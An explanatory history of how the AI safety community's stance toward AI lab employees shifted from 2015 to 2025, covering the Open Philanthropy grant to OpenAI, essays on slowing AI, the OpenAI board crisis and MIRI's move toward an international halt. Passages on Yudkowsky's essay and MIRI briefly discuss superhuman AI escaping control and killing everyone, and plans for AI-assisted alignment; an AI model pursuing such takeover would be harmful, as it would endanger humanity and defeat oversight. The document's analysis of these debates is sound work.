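# How the AI safety community's attitudes toward AI lab employees changed, 2015 to 2025

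## How close was the AI safety community to the AI labs before ChatGPT?

Between 2015 and 2025, the people most worried about advanced AI changed how they treated the people who build it. At first they funded, advised and in a few cases lived with employees of the leading AI companies. By 2025, some were protesting outside those companies' offices and arguing that working there should carry a moral stigma, while others still took jobs there.

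The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, writers and activists who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many are rationalists, from the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Many are effective altruists (EAs), who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and debate how to do so on the EA Forum. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), an outside study that traced the field's funding, found a tight network that recruits and holds together partly through such forums and through career advisers like the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The largest funder in these years was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

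"AI labs" are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Three matter most to this history: DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which started as a San Francisco nonprofit in 2015; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Capabilities work at a lab makes AI systems more powerful. Safety work, which people do both inside and outside the labs, aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It matters whom a complaint was about, because someone can resent a lab but admire its safety staff, or think well of the lab and object only to the engineers who make its models more powerful.

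People from the AI safety community, or people persuaded by its arguments, helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence (machine intelligence far above the human level) and took its dangers seriously very early. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI after hearing the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that Musk had hoped a Mars colony would be a refuge, until DeepMind's Demis Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligence could follow people there. Some of OpenAI's safety staff left to found Anthropic, which they presented as a more careful rival. It soon raised $580 million. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in August 2022 that most of this money came from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by the safety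 pitch. He was less sure that the founding ideals had lasted, at least at DeepMind, where Google had been taking away the lab's independence.

### The OpenAI grant

Ties between the AI safety community and the labs are easier to document through grants than through friendships. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a general support grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

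Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money it gave. It thought transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within twenty years or even sooner. If it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Very few labs were in that position, and OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the leading two. Open Philanthropy reasoned that a funder working closely with one of them could raise the standing of safety research, improve careers in it, and be better placed to respond to whatever happened. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought OpenAI's leaders held values close to its own, and it expected continued progress in AI to be good for society on the whole.

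In two sentences near the bottom of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later became Anthropic's chief executive and president, respectively. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs to be close to, but it did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it consulted on that point. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

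These ties don't prove that friendship drove the decision, and the funder disclosed them publicly. But in 2017 the funder treated a shared house and an upcoming marriage as facts to disclose, not as reasons to withhold the grant. Amodei and Christiano had also co-written a well-known safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the disclosure shows closeness to safety researchers at a lab. It gives no evidence either way about friendships with capabilities staff.

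Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years that year, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. In 2016 it had given MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Since then, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy trusted had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. The eight-to-one ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in esteem, because Open Philanthropy disliked supplying too large a share of anyone's budget and was already aiming to cover about half of MIRI's, while OpenAI had other large sources of money. It is harder to explain why Open Philanthropy formed a partnership with OpenAI on the strength of shared values but still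 expressed doubts about MIRI, the oldest AI safety organisation, when increasing its grant.

The board seat's effect is hard to establish. In a later EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what a board would have done without a particular member. According to this account, OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and would not have minded a refusal, so OpenAI probably did not depend on the money.

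The community supplied staff as well as money. In 2020 a former MIRI employee advised LessWrong readers who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI, especially on teams that dealt with existential risk. 80,000 Hours advertised OpenAI vacancies on its job board, including some unrelated to safety, according to a complaint by EA Forum user agrippa in *agrippa's shortform*.

### Early objections

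Open Philanthropy knew the case against OpenAI when it made the grant. Its grant page cites Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published the month OpenAI launched. OpenAI's founders had proposed sharing their research freely so that no single company could monopolise powerful AI. Alexander responded by imagining a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the least careful team determines how fast AI is developed.

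Alexander allowed that openness might still be worthwhile if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But if an AI could go from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman intelligence within weeks, he argued, there would be no period in which everyone having their own AI helped anybody. He criticized the strategy but had no harsh words for the people carrying it out, and he ended by hoping that they knew something he did not. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had become more cautious about openness, and it knew of no clear disagreement that remained.

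Hoffman objected to OpenAI existing at all. If its research did lead towards superintelligence, he argued, a second leading lab made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and a team that fears losing a race skimps on safety. If it did not, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention, including Karnofsky's time, away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the actual problem. Hoffman pointed out that the grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI risk organisations combined. In a follow-up post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he argued that thirty million dollars was a small sum to an organisation expecting a billion-dollar endowment, so OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public endorsement.

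Hoffman objected to OpenAI and its funder, but he was warm about employees. He called Christiano, a former housemate, one of the most careful and insightful safety thinkers he knew. He also reported that he had talked to many people in the AI risk community and found nobody who would defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion. This reflects only the people he talked to, but it suggests more private doubt than one would expect from the grant record. One commenter thanked him for saying what many had probably been thinking.

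Other replies to Hoffman defended the lab. One argued that it might stop Google from gaining an unassailable lead, and another wondered whether more people like Christiano on the inside could steer it. A commenter described a machine learning researcher who was more worried about being murdered by rationalists than about superintelligence. A reply, evidently Hoffman's, begged any reader who was considering violence against AI researchers not to do it. An anonymous programmer claimed to have received death threats from LessWrong users, including one in person at a meetup. Another regular wrote that such threats broke the site's rules, asked for names and evidence, and raised the possibility of a hoax. The programmer declined to give any names, citing his family's safety, so the claim remains unsupported. Still, the exchange shows that people on the community's main forum were already discussing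 some AI researchers' fear of the community in 2017.

The argument over OpenAI came back in August 2020, when a LessWrong user asked whether its work might be unintentionally increasing existential risk. The former MIRI employee who recommended jobs at OpenAI did so in reply, and also explained why the question was so hard to discuss in public. They said the best-informed people were close to OpenAI and watched their words. It was easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were lowering the risk, but very difficult to name three who were raising it, because doing so could hurt the speaker socially and because of what might happen to the three. The former employee also thought OpenAI had improved. In their view, it was less open than its name implied, which was good, and a larger share of its technical staff worked on risk than at DeepMind. In October 2021, another LessWrong post discussed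 how to think about OpenAI and how to deal with it.

### Ostracism or alliance

agrippa made it about the employees. The post carries no date, but agrippa linked to it in a LessWrong discussion of a spring 2022 post, which places it around the beginning of that year. What prompted it was meeting yet another capabilities researcher, this time a guest at an effective altruist fellowship run by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. If EAs agreed that capabilities research was among the worst things a person could do, agrippa asked, why did they treat the people who did it as normal company? EAs would surely shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry. The post made an exception for researchers who held that safety work required some capabilities work, and was aimed at people with regular jobs at OpenAI or its competitors. What seemed to bother agrippa most was the lack of any quarrel. A person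 who sold AI for a living had met ethical questions with little more than a shrug, and the norm of charity towards others made it hard to press the point.

Most respondents opposed ostracism, for different reasons. One argued that capabilities jobs were the best training for later safety work, and agrippa replied that nobody seemed to know how many people ever made that move. Another thought that if EAs avoided the top labs, less careful people would fill the posts, and that shunning the safety-conscious researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI would be a huge mistake. But agrippa had not proposed shunning safety researchers, and the two sides partly talked past each other on this point. A third doubted that ostracism could work, because the safety community was much smaller than the capabilities community and might only drive people away from alignment. Others were closer to agrippa's view. One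 agreed that the community did too little to discourage capabilities work, but preferred to stay cordial with such researchers while telling them that their work was very harmful. Another refused to associate with anyone doing serious capabilities research. Years later, someone who appears to be Richard Ngo, who had argued for charity in the thread, conceded in a reply that agrippa had been closer to the truth.

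agrippa left that link in a discussion of *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (2022). The post, by a LessWrong user called lc, proposed persuading top researchers to stop working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly everything. lc had heard informally that the idea was taboo. Some commenters denied this, including one who had been discussing the idea with people for about five years, but several recognised the feeling, and one called tolerance of powerful groups a core part of EA culture. A commenter who had long defended that tolerance compared the situation with AGI to one in which there were no climate scientists and the only recognised experts on fossil fuels were oil company engineers. On this reasoning, the sensible course was to win over the industry's own experts, which meant not antagonising them and not calling for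 bans yet. The commenter had recently changed sides, mainly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 rather than 2040, which left little time for slow persuasion.

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexander also compared AI to the fossil fuel industry. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmental activists were all friends, went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. He wrote that AI was like that, and that readers most often asked him why the AI safety movement didn't fight the companies, or at least mildly disapprove of friends who went into capabilities research.

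His main objection was that a campaign of shame would do the most damage to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the most sensitive to shame because they had safety teams and listened to the community's arguments. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He described the choice as one between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. The community would also lose the labs' funding for real safety research, their safety teams' access to the newest models, and the chance to agree on stopgap measures such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety, and open hostility could make them see the community much as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. So he thought the case for breaking the alliance was "pretty slim".

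Much of the argument depends on the length of the delay. Alexander admitted that he had invented his dates and that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, in which case the extra thirty years could be enough to solve alignment. He also assumed that the three labs would keep caring more than their rivals, though he suspected that Anthropic would eventually change for the worse. That December, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that there were ways to slow AI down besides shame. Alexander was open to heavy regulation, preferably with the companies' agreement.

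A 2023 reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, argued more simply that the two sides were close because they wanted the same thing. Safety and capabilities researchers both tended to believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the best tool for getting there. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to give an AGI human values. The reply compared AI safety researchers to environmentalists who work on safer pipelines and cleaner coal. Unlike most environmentalists, those people see fossil fuels as the best way to reach the future they want, and nobody would be surprised to meet them at an oil company's party or to see one of them start a fracking firm. The reply called for more counterparts to solar and nuclear power campaigners, people who hope for the same future but refuse to treat AGI as inevitable. It relies on general impressions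 rather than a survey, but Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant page fits its account of the closeness well.

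## What turned many in the community against the labs between 2022 and 2024?

When Scott Alexander defended friendship with the labs in August 2022, he assumed that the leading three were more careful than their rivals and that friends could influence those three. Both beliefs became harder to hold before the end of the year. In early November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid a fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT.

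### ChatGPT and the race

ChatGPT let anyone use a language model through a chat window, and it set off a commercial race. Google hurried out a competitor called Bard. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

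That February OpenAI also published a statement promising more caution as its systems approached human-level AI. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared it to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, without apologizing for the past or changing anything now. Chatbots might be harmless in themselves, he wrote, but they "burn timeline", meaning they bring dangerous AI closer and leave researchers less time to learn to control it. The estimate for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected an overreaction, but taken at face value, the change cut the time left from twenty years to eight.

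Alexander then set out the best case for OpenAI's speed. A careful lab might build a lead now and use that lead for safety work later, when the systems available for study would be more informative. Fast progress now might also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, leaving later progress to depend on buying computers, which is slow and conspicuous. And an early accident might frighten governments into acting. He doubted all of this. No lab had kept a large lead, since competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months. The plan also required companies that were racing now to behave responsibly later. This was a considerable retreat from his argument of the previous August, which had relied on careful labs staying ahead.

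He was much gentler about the staff. He wrote that people at OpenAI had been very nice to him and that he liked them, but people at FTX had been nice to him too, and he now wished he had given that less weight. He still recommended thanking OpenAI for its promises and holding the company to them. A former climate activist who had organised a protest outside Exxon's offices replied on the EA Forum that, uncertainties aside, the AI safety community had created the race.

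### Grace's case for slowing down

Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a long answer to Alexander's August essay. She found it odd that people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed stopping a dangerous one as too ambitious. She had no strong view on whether to adopt any particular measure, but thought the first guess should be "probably". She said that people in her part of the community had usually answered "of course not" and changed the subject.

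To answer the objection that slowing down would hand victory to someone worse, she asked what game the labs were playing. In a simple arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends up with more takes the other player's ten units. Grace then changed the rules so that any building at all destroys everything both players own. In another version the destruction happens only half the time, and if the players survive, the ordinary arms race resumes. Her rules give you these payoffs:

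| | Arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building destroys everything half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only they build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary arms race, you should build regardless of what the other player does. If building always means destruction, you should never build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, you should copy the other player, so two players who trust each other to hold back have no reason to start. With these payoffs, you should build regardless of what the other player does only if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and counting extinction as a bigger loss would lower that threshold. Her conclusion that a rival's existence doesn't by itself make racing sensible doesn't depend on these exact numbers.

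She also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though you lose the race. This result depends heavily on her assumption that half of your safety work carries over to the rival. Friends who argued with her doubted that the rival would use that work.

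Some people had told Grace that campaigning for slower progress would mean "defecting" against capabilities researchers who were friends of the community. She replied that many of those researchers took the risk seriously themselves, and that none of them had a moral right to endanger the world. She thought people who feared retaliation from the labs should say "we might get punished" instead of suggesting betrayal. She added that plenty of people outside the AI safety community could campaign without betraying anyone. Her list of legitimate methods ranged from limits on computing power to "public reproof" and stigma against risky actions, though she also said a cheerful hello to her "AI capabilities friends" in the same essay.

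### The Lightcone offices

A month later, these doubts contributed to a decision to close one of the community's own offices. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. Some 500 to 600 people had used it, and rent alone was $70,000 a month. In January 2023 Lightcone's leaders, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, told members that the office would close in March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the internal messages that explained why.

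Habryka had run the office on the assumption that the community was roughly on track and that helping it grow was good for the world. He no longer believed this confidently enough to justify the expense. FTX had accelerated his loss of trust, but many of his other reasons concerned the labs. He thought the community's ideas and people had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world with none of the three labs, though he was quite uncertain. He also suspected that safety research had helped start the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had begun largely as safety work, and Habryka guessed that it had drawn in a great deal of investment by removing an obstacle to selling AI products.

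The criticism extended to Anthropic, the lab with the strongest claim to being careful. Habryka described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to earn a seat at the table, then behaving better than everyone else once AI became dangerous. He thought this might work, but it required trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than he had been to judge that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, the community was just adding another competitor to an arms race. Pace thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed from a distance to be disastrously optimistic about how easy alignment would be.

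Some of the opposition to the labs predates ChatGPT. Habryka wrote in an October 2022 list that the community should try to delay AI, that this would probably bring conflict with capabilities organisations, and that the conflict was worth it. He complained that much alignment research was hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and blamed this partly on the community's social closeness to top capabilities researchers. Influential people had also asked him to remove or moderate LessWrong posts, including some that said OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously. He admitted that his gloom might partly be ordinary alienation, as his social world had become more professional and less familiar.

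The messages are good evidence of how two well-placed organisers felt, but weaker evidence of what the hundreds of people who used the office thought. In them, the organisers blame lab leaders, community institutions and Habryka's own past work, but don't ask anyone to shun lab employees. Lightcone later opened a conference venue, Lighthaven, with paying customers and a more selective group of residents.

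### The pause letter and the Time essay

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly, and said that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) later reported more than 30,000 signatories.

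LessWrong users were divided over the letter. Several disliked how signatures were handled, after the list included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, without his consent. One regular wanted a pause but refused to sign, objecting that the letter placed too much trust in governments and implied that the labs could work out reliable safety protocols in six months. Another commenter made nearly the same arms-race argument as Alexander had the year before, that OpenAI was ahead and at least acknowledged existential risk, and that a pause would use up its lead and leave several labs about level. A defender of the letter dismissed the worry that it would alienate capabilities researchers, calling that a problem from before 2020. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent.

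Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his essay for Time, published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. He expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone. OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and he wrote that just hearing this plan should make a sensible person panic. He said DeepMind had no plan at all. Three months earlier, Grace had cited him as someone who worried that spreading fear, as he did in this essay, would alienate the top labs.

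In the essay, Yudkowsky criticized the companies severely but showed some sympathy for the people in them. He wrote that many researchers building these systems also expected a catastrophe and said so more readily in private than in public. They all kept working because each believed that quitting would change nothing when others would carry on. He called this a stupid state of affairs and asked the rest of humanity to help the industry solve its "collective action problem". On this view, employees needed a law that bound everyone, and shaming them individually would do little. Some readers were more alarmed by the proposed remedy. In the EA Forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter treated the call for military strikes as a reason to take seriously the movement's own warnings against using expected consequences to justify extreme actions.

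Not everyone who supported a pause was hostile to OpenAI. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, had signed the letter early and promoted it. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch (2023) put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20%, but still felt positive about OpenAI overall. He thought its public products had let society discuss AI in concrete terms. He also thought its openness made it an easier target than quieter labs, and that attacking it for being open would teach other companies to say less. He was much harsher on Microsoft, which he wanted banned from training large models. He regretted not objecting when safety advocates were, as he remembered it, incredibly rude to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and thought they shared the blame for LeCun's later hostility to their arguments.

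### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's structure did not work as designed, which made Critch's position harder to hold. A nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had come with a seat on that board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. In a memo quoted in the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, wrote that his lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company properly.

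Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in solidarity, and Microsoft offered both men a new research division. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, signed it too. Altman was chief executive again within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

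This was a serious setback for people who had defended closeness to OpenAI as a source of influence. An anonymous post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback* (2023), argued that the community had bet tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade of "ingratiating ourselves" on the belief that board seats would provide influence, and had lost. Its author, whose job was to be a friendly face of AI safety, still put cooperation first but suggested an open letter about Altman, an investigation into allegations against him, pressure from governments, and pressure on friends.

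The last of these was aimed at ordinary employees. The author imagined that the head of ExxonMobil had fallen out with the company's environmental oversight board, and that a friend who worked there publicly threatened to resign unless the board went. If the friend did this without knowing what the dispute was about, it would badly undermine the author's confidence in the friend's morality. The author knew many people who had signed the OpenAI letter and planned to have a "gentle but probing conversation" with each of them, without pushing hard enough to damage the friendship. Earlier critics had mostly objected to what people worked on, but this one blamed employees for a public act and did not distinguish between safety and capabilities staff.

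Because 97% of the company signed, a signature was weak evidence of what any one person thought about safety. Employees who stood to make money from their shares had reason to sign, but so did anyone who feared that OpenAI would collapse or who didn't want to be one of 23 holdouts. Several replies also questioned the idea that commercial interests had prevailed over safety. One pointed out that traders on a prediction market didn't consider a safety dispute a likely cause. Another favoured Mowshowitz's account, in which a clash between a start-up mindset and an academic one turned into a power struggle. The same commenter guessed that OpenAI's staff put the chance of AI catastrophe anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Employees with such different views would have split over an open safety dispute, so their near-unanimity suggested that they didn't see the affair as one.

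On the EA Forum, one commenter warned that Altman had just outplayed two senior effective altruists and might do it again. The same commenter thought some of the "gentle" proposals were quite aggressive. Another thought effective altruists had been far too friendly to AI companies and too eager to work for them, and that this had confused the public about how dangerous they believed AI to be. This second commenter argued that since OpenAI had stopped being cooperative, the community should too.

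The affair also led some in the community to reassess the bargain with Altman. In John Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the rationalist forums, wrote that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" by giving Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and had then largely refrained from criticising OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that the community had never had much leverage, since Altman had largely built OpenAI, could have covered Open Philanthropy's donation himself, and had given the board the power to fire him. In gwern's view, Altman had been sincere at the time and changed his mind once the company became enormously valuable. Wei Dai answered that the community could have declined to back him and criticised from outside, or at least made the freedom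 to criticise a public condition of its support.

### The 2024 departures

Wei Dai wished the community had secured, among other policies, a right for current and former employees to criticise OpenAI in public. Five months later it emerged that OpenAI had been restricting such criticism. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the Superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

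Days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company released most former employees from the agreements.

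The agreements weakened one of the better arguments for having safety-minded people inside a lab, that they would raise the alarm if things went wrong, because outsiders could no longer treat an ex-employee's silence as reassurance. The news reflected worse on OpenAI than on its safety staff. Several of them had given up their jobs over the company's behavior, and Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up a great deal of money as well. Sutskever started a rival company in June. Improve the News' *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever launches rival AI startup* gave two opposing interpretations of the departures. One was that so many insiders leaving over safety should alarm the public, and the other was that OpenAI was still committed to safety and better placed than anyone to provide it.

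### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January, MIRI had already drawn the more drastic conclusion that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its reasons had little to do with OpenAI's conduct. MIRI's own research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed by 2020. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had then impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

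ChatGPT also had an encouraging effect for MIRI, which found that politicians and the public were more willing to hear about extinction than it had assumed. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests for their probability of an AI doomsday. So MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

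Some people disagreed with MIRI's update, including Lisa Thiergart, who worked there. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and expected more from influencing decision-makers at the labs than from regulation in the next few years. A LessWrong commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever worked directly on the alignment problem with original ideas, and thought this was too few to show that it was hopeless. Others welcomed the change, including an EA Forum commenter who reasoned that if nobody could speed up alignment work, people had to slow down capabilities work.

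That reasoning matters for relations with the labs, because people who expect only governments to prevent disaster need the labs' help, models and goodwill much less than people who expect safety researchers to solve alignment.

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote its *2024 Communications Strategy*. The stated objective was "Shut it Down", which meant persuading the major powers to end the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, arguing that plenty of other organisations were already doing that, that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a softened message could not win such drastic measures. She wrote that many people at those other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version of their views in public.

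Neither document judges individual lab employees or tells anyone how to treat them. Duleba's main audiences were policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Technical people remained an audience partly because their criticism could hold MIRI to a high standard. She addressed the labs as institutions, asking them and governments to prepare an "off-switch" so they could halt dangerous development later. MIRI as an organisation would not invest in protests, though some of its staff attended them.

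The strategy also mentioned plans for a short book for general readers, which MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 listed as forthcoming. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented the case for an international halt to a mass audience.

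## How did the norms toward individual lab employees change?

People on the EA Forum and LessWrong had been arguing about how to treat a friend who works at a lab since at least 2022, when agrippa called for ostracism. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the lab employees' defenders were losing the argument. MIRI's strategy papers gave no advice on the question.

*Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) asked effective altruists not to criticise individuals' career choices unless the person wanted feedback, though they could still criticise organisations. Eevee, an EA Forum user, had overheard a guest teasing a friend at a party during an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. The friend worked at a large AI safety organisation that also made AI more powerful, and the guest joked that anyone who worked there was "selling out"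 and adding to the risk of human extinction. Eevee worried that this attitude was spreading, and argued that outsiders rarely know why a person took a job, that people resent unsolicited advice, and that nobody yet knows which approach to safety will work.

Many readers took the post, published on 5 March 2023, as a defence of capabilities researchers. Eevee edited it to clarify that it covered only people doing safety work at the big labs. Eevee also said in the comments that it seemed morally wrong for engineers with plenty of other options to choose capabilities research.

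Oliver Habryka of Lightcone had replied within half an hour. He thought a person's career should affect their standing among effective altruists, because most of their effect on the world would come from it. He knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities work. He would respect people less for doing it and didn't want them as members in good standing unless they had a very good reason, though he would still trade with them and hear their ideas. He called taking such a job to donate the salary more reprehensible than Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. When a reader objected, he conceded that the average capabilities researcher did less harm than Bankman-Fried, and said he didn't want most people to react as strongly as they would to fraud. He also asked critics to be honest without being unpleasant.

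Habryka judged safety staff less harshly but didn't exempt them. He warned that a lab could attach the word "safety" to work that mainly made money, and he thought worse of people who did capabilities work under that label. Another commenter, levin, pointed out that a norm against judging individuals would also have protected the staff of FTX, where awkward questions might have done a lot of good.

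Eevee's post ended with a score of −4, and Habryka's first reply with +60. At least one reader downvoted the post for its original wording, so the score probably understates support for sparing safety staff. It still suggests that by early 2023 few forum users wanted a general rule against criticising people for where they worked.

Two years later, Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, took the opposite position to Eevee's. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told everyone at a frontier lab to quit, including people who had joined to improve it. She had favoured putting safety people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small, but thought they no longer had any real influence after ChatGPT. Her post of 9 April scored +2 on the EA Forum, little better than Eevee's. The most popular reply, at +52, came from Owen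 Cotton-Barratt, who called the advice overstated and probably harmful. He wanted readers to be able to consider that they might be a "henchman of a supervillain", Elmore's image for lab employees, but objected to presenting it as the deep truth.

### The career advisers

80,000 Hours influenced these choices more than any forum post did, because its job board sent applicants to the labs. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, complained in a private email that the board advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in IT support, product management and prompt engineering under a heading that described them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen published the email on the EA Forum and wrote that 80,000 Hours had removed one listing and changed little else.

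In early 2024, Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety researchers could not catch up with engineers who kept making models larger and more complex, and that their findings could help those engineers. Ellen also argued that competition would pull the researchers towards commercial work, and that their presence would help the lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab could be the best next step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety, and that this was why the organisation's job board listed such roles.

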